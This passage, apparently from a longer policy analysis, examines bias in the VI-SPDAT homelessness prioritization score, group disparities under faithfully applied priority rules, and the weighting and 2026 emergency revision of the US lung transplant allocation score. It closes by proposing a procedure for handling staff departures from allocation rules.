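Homelessness services adopted the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) largely to make caseworkers' decisions more consistent. The federal government had told local services to use a standard assessment but did not require this one, and many chose it because it was short and free. An interviewer asks about topics such as health, drug use, violence and time spent homeless, and adds up points. In the second version for single adults, scores run from 0 to 17, and a score of 8 or more suggests that the person may need long-term supportive housing.

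The score was easy to check and apply, but it did not measure vulnerability very well. *Reliability and validity of the VI-SPDAT in real-world implementation* (Brown and colleagues, 2018) found that people often got different scores when reassessed. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey and colleagues, 2019) found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people, which gave them less priority for housing. In late 2020, OrgCode, the consultancy behind the tool, announced that it would be phased out.

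A lower average score alone doesn't prove bias, because the groups could differ in need. A direct test would compare the earlier scores of people in each group who later suffered similar harm. Still, there is good reason to suspect the questions, because people score higher if they tell a stranger about addiction, illness or abuse, and those who have had bad experiences with public agencies may be less willing to do that.

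A small difference in average scores can matter a lot when housing is scarce. Suppose two groups are equally vulnerable, but one averages 7 and the other 6, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If everyone who scores above 8 gets housing, 37% of the first group and 25% of the second do. If there is only enough housing for people who score above 12, the shares fall to 4.8% and 2.3%, so members of the first group are about twice as likely to get a place.

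The tool's faults don't show that caseworkers made better decisions before it arrived. To find out, researchers would need to compare what happened to similar households under both systems. An agency that stops using the score must also find another way to choose among households. A model trained on placements from the VI-SPDAT years would be a poor substitute, since it would learn to copy the old scores.

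### Fair within each category, unequal overall

Replacing a biased score with an accurate one would not remove every gap between groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that an agency can apply a priority rule faithfully, treat everyone in a category alike and still help one group much more than another. The share of group *s* that gets help is

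$$G_s = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,s}\,P_i}{N_s}$$

where *n_{i,s}* is the number of people from the group in category *i*, *P_i* is the chance of help for anyone in that category, and *N_s* is the size of the group. Groups get different results if they are spread differently across the categories.

For example, suppose an agency ranks 100 people in families, 60 of them refugees, above 100 single adults, 40 of them refugees. The table compares this strict ranking with a weighted rule that reserves 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults.

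| Rule | Places | Refugees helped | Others helped | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families first | 20 | 12% | 8% | 4 | 1.50 |
| Families first | 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 1.50 |
| Families first | 150 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 1.14 |
| 70% to families, 30% to single adults | 20 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 1.6 | 1.17 |

With 20 places, the gap under the strict ranking is only four percentage points, but refugees are 1.5 times as likely as non-refugees to get help. An official who looks at the gap and an applicant who compares the chances could reasonably disagree about how serious this is. If the top category had contained only refugees, the ratio of their chances to those of non-refugees would have been infinite.

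Moon and Guha made a similar comparison by applying hypothetical priority rules to real shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. If 5% of the shelter population got housing and families came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would be housed, which they give as a 26% higher chance for refugees. A 70–30 weighting would reduce the difference to 13%.

Moon and Guha cite ethnographic studies to suggest that homeless people experience the ratio more than the gap, but they did not test this themselves. Their model also doesn't measure need. The weighted rule narrows the difference by housing some single adults ahead of families, and if those families are in greater danger, the model can't show the harm of making them wait. Moon and Guha don't argue against setting priorities, but their finding means that an agency can't answer a complaint about unequal results just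 by proving that its staff followed the rule.

### New weights for lungs

The committee that replaced the 2018 lung rule started from inferred weights and then discussed what they should be. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* gives the baseline weights from the old rule as 81% for distance, 7% for medical urgency and 3% for survival after transplant.

In 2020 the committee and members of the wider transplant community each completed an Analytic Hierarchy Process exercise. Participants compare factors two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and a calculation turns these judgments about what should count into weights. The table shows how the weights developed, in percent. A dash means the OPTN's paper gives no figure.

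| Factor | Old rule, inferred | Community, 2020 | Committee, October 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and other placement efficiency | 81 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 10 | 15 |
| Medical urgency | 7 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes matching harder | – | 17.8 | 17.5 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being a child | – | 22.3 | 31.6 | 20 | 18.9 |
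| Having been a living donor | – | – | – | 5 | 4.7 |

The fall from 81% to 10% overstates how much changed, because the old figure depends on including candidates thousands of miles away. Among candidates within 500 miles, Stewart and colleagues' weights would give distance about 32%. The inferred figure was still useful because it led people to ask whether distance should count so much, though the committee did not treat it as an answer to that question.

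The final score doesn't simply follow either exercise, since it gives survival after transplant 25%, more than the community or the committee had given it. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports computer simulations of two years of lung allocation under the old rule and six possible scores. The committee saw these simulations before settling the weights. In the simulations, 435 people died waiting under the old rule, 260 under the version that became policy, and 231 under a version that counted urgency twice as heavily as survival after transplant.

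The committee therefore accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than it had to, in return for more transplants going to people likely to live for a long time afterwards. The simulation could not confirm the expected longer-term benefit, because it followed recipients for only two years and their survival was similar under all the versions. People had to decide how many later years of life would justify an earlier death, since the simulation could not settle that either.

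### Results since 2023

In the first year of the new score, transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. Deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. These results are encouraging, but the score probably didn't cause all of the improvement. The supply of donors also grew considerably in 2024, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. The simulations had predicted a slightly lower transplant rate, so something they left out must have changed.

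The committee also found problems and tried to correct them. It revised the points for blood type in September 2023, six months after the score began, because patients with type O can receive lungs only from type O donors. OPTN (2025) recorded in May that about 14.5% of lungs from type O donors still went to people with other blood types. Patients with diseases of the lungs' blood vessels were also more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after a review board had granted them extra priority. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports continuing disparities for type O patients and for those whose antibodies rule out many donors.

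### The emergency change of 2026

In October 2025, HRSA reported that lungs had been given out of sequence more often since the new score began. The network's board asked the lung committee for changes. The committee considered raising the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and reducing the points for distant hospitals more steeply. In simulations, these changes shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of hospitals in the first 25 places on a match run from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

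OPTN (2025) summarizes the committee's November 17 meeting, where a HRSA representative argued that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most. That is relevant evidence, but a member replied that compliance had improved over the previous two months with no change to the score. Twelve members recommended leaving the weights alone while they gathered more data. Nine then chose the 15% option as a fallback in case the board insisted on acting, and three abstained.

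Three days later the board approved the higher weight as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. The extra five points come proportionally from every other factor, so the weight on placement efficiency relative to urgency rises by 59%. The change took effect in May 2026. According to OPTN's summary, public comment had to begin within six months of that date, and the change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

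This decision satisfied some of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. The board met in public, gave a reason and set an expiry date. But the change came nearly six months after the vote, which was enough time to consult people first. At the same meeting, the board was planning a 30-day public comment period for a different policy.

Patients and doctors objected strongly. The Lung Transplant Foundation and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation said the board had not shown that the change would work, and feared that it would harm patients with type O blood and people far from donors. Neeraj Sinha first criticized the change, then partly changed his mind. In a comment in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, he argued that more weight on distance might discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they are extremely ill. That is possible, but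 it wasn't the board's main reason, and nobody has yet shown that it happens.

HRSA's representative told the committee that useful data would be available in about two months. That may be long enough to see whether staff skip fewer patients, but not whether more patients die. The simulations by Valapour and colleagues produced 260 deaths over two years, or about 22 every two months, and chance alone could put a two-month count anywhere from 13 to 31. Raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% added nine deaths over the two years, or less than one every two months. Two months of data couldn't reveal an effect that small. The 2026 change may have a different effect, because the simulations took the five percentage points only from urgency and survival. One board member wanted separate figures for each organ to judge the change, but these were still in development in June 2026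 (OPTN, 2026).

The board in effect moved the rule closer to what some procurement organizations were already doing. This can be the right response if staff have found a real fault in the rule. But it also rewards them for breaking it before anyone has shown that the rule is wrong.

### A procedure for the next divergence

None of the four answers works for every case, mainly because divergences have different causes. An institution can sort them in four steps:

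1. **Find the cause.** Investigators first remove data errors and permitted exceptions. They then find out whether staff lacked the means to follow the rule, met a case it did not foresee, disagreed with it or had something to gain. They should also look for harm where staff complied, as they did with the kidney equation.
2. **Identify who has authority.** If the rule leaves a choice to staff, they may make it. If it doesn't, only the body that wrote the rule can change it. People who departed from a rule shouldn't be the only judges of whether they were right to do so.
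3. **Compare outcomes.** The comparison has to include people who lost their turn and people who never reached the list, as well as those who received something.
4. **Ask what can be undone.** A network can restore lost waiting time, but it can't take back a transplanted organ or revive someone who died waiting. The harder the possible harm is to undo, the stronger the evidence should be before anyone departs from the rule or changes it.

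The institution should also decide in advance who is in charge until the process is complete.

| What investigators find | Who decides in the meantime | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not follow the rule in time | The senior person on duty | Staff depart from it in that case, record the reason at once and send it for outside review |
| The rule did not foresee the case | The senior person on duty, with an independent colleague if time allows | They follow the rule's stated aims and report the gap |
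| Staff disagree with the rule, but evidence of harm is weak | The body that wrote the rule | Staff follow it, and the body answers their objection by a fixed date |
| There is strong evidence that the rule harms people | The body that wrote the rule, by emergency vote | It suspends the faulty part, sets an expiry date and keeps the records needed for repair |
| Staff or their institution gained from the departure | The regulator | Staff return to the rule while the regulator investigates |

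This procedure supports suspending the kidney equation quickly, because the adjustment was clearly delaying people's access to the list and hospitals could use an equation without it. An agency could stop using the VI-SPDAT score to choose between individual households, have two trained caseworkers decide and give written reasons, and compare the results while it develops a replacement.

The lung case is harder to decide. Skipping was already declining, nobody had shown that the weight on distance caused it, and some of the possible harm was irreversible. The procedure would therefore have favoured the committee's recommendation to keep the 2023 weights and gather more data. HRSA could reply that being skipped can also do irreversible harm, and its representative told the committee that the practice had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. That is a strong reason to enforce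 the match run, but it justifies new weights only if they would reduce skipping enough to outweigh any extra deaths.

For decisions 5 and 9, the hospital should check the transport records first. If the sicker patients could not have arrived in time, the staff acted reasonably, and the hospital should propose adding a travel limit to the rule. If they could have, and the staff preferred local people, the rule stands, and the next organ should go to the sicker patient even if that patient lives 200 miles away.
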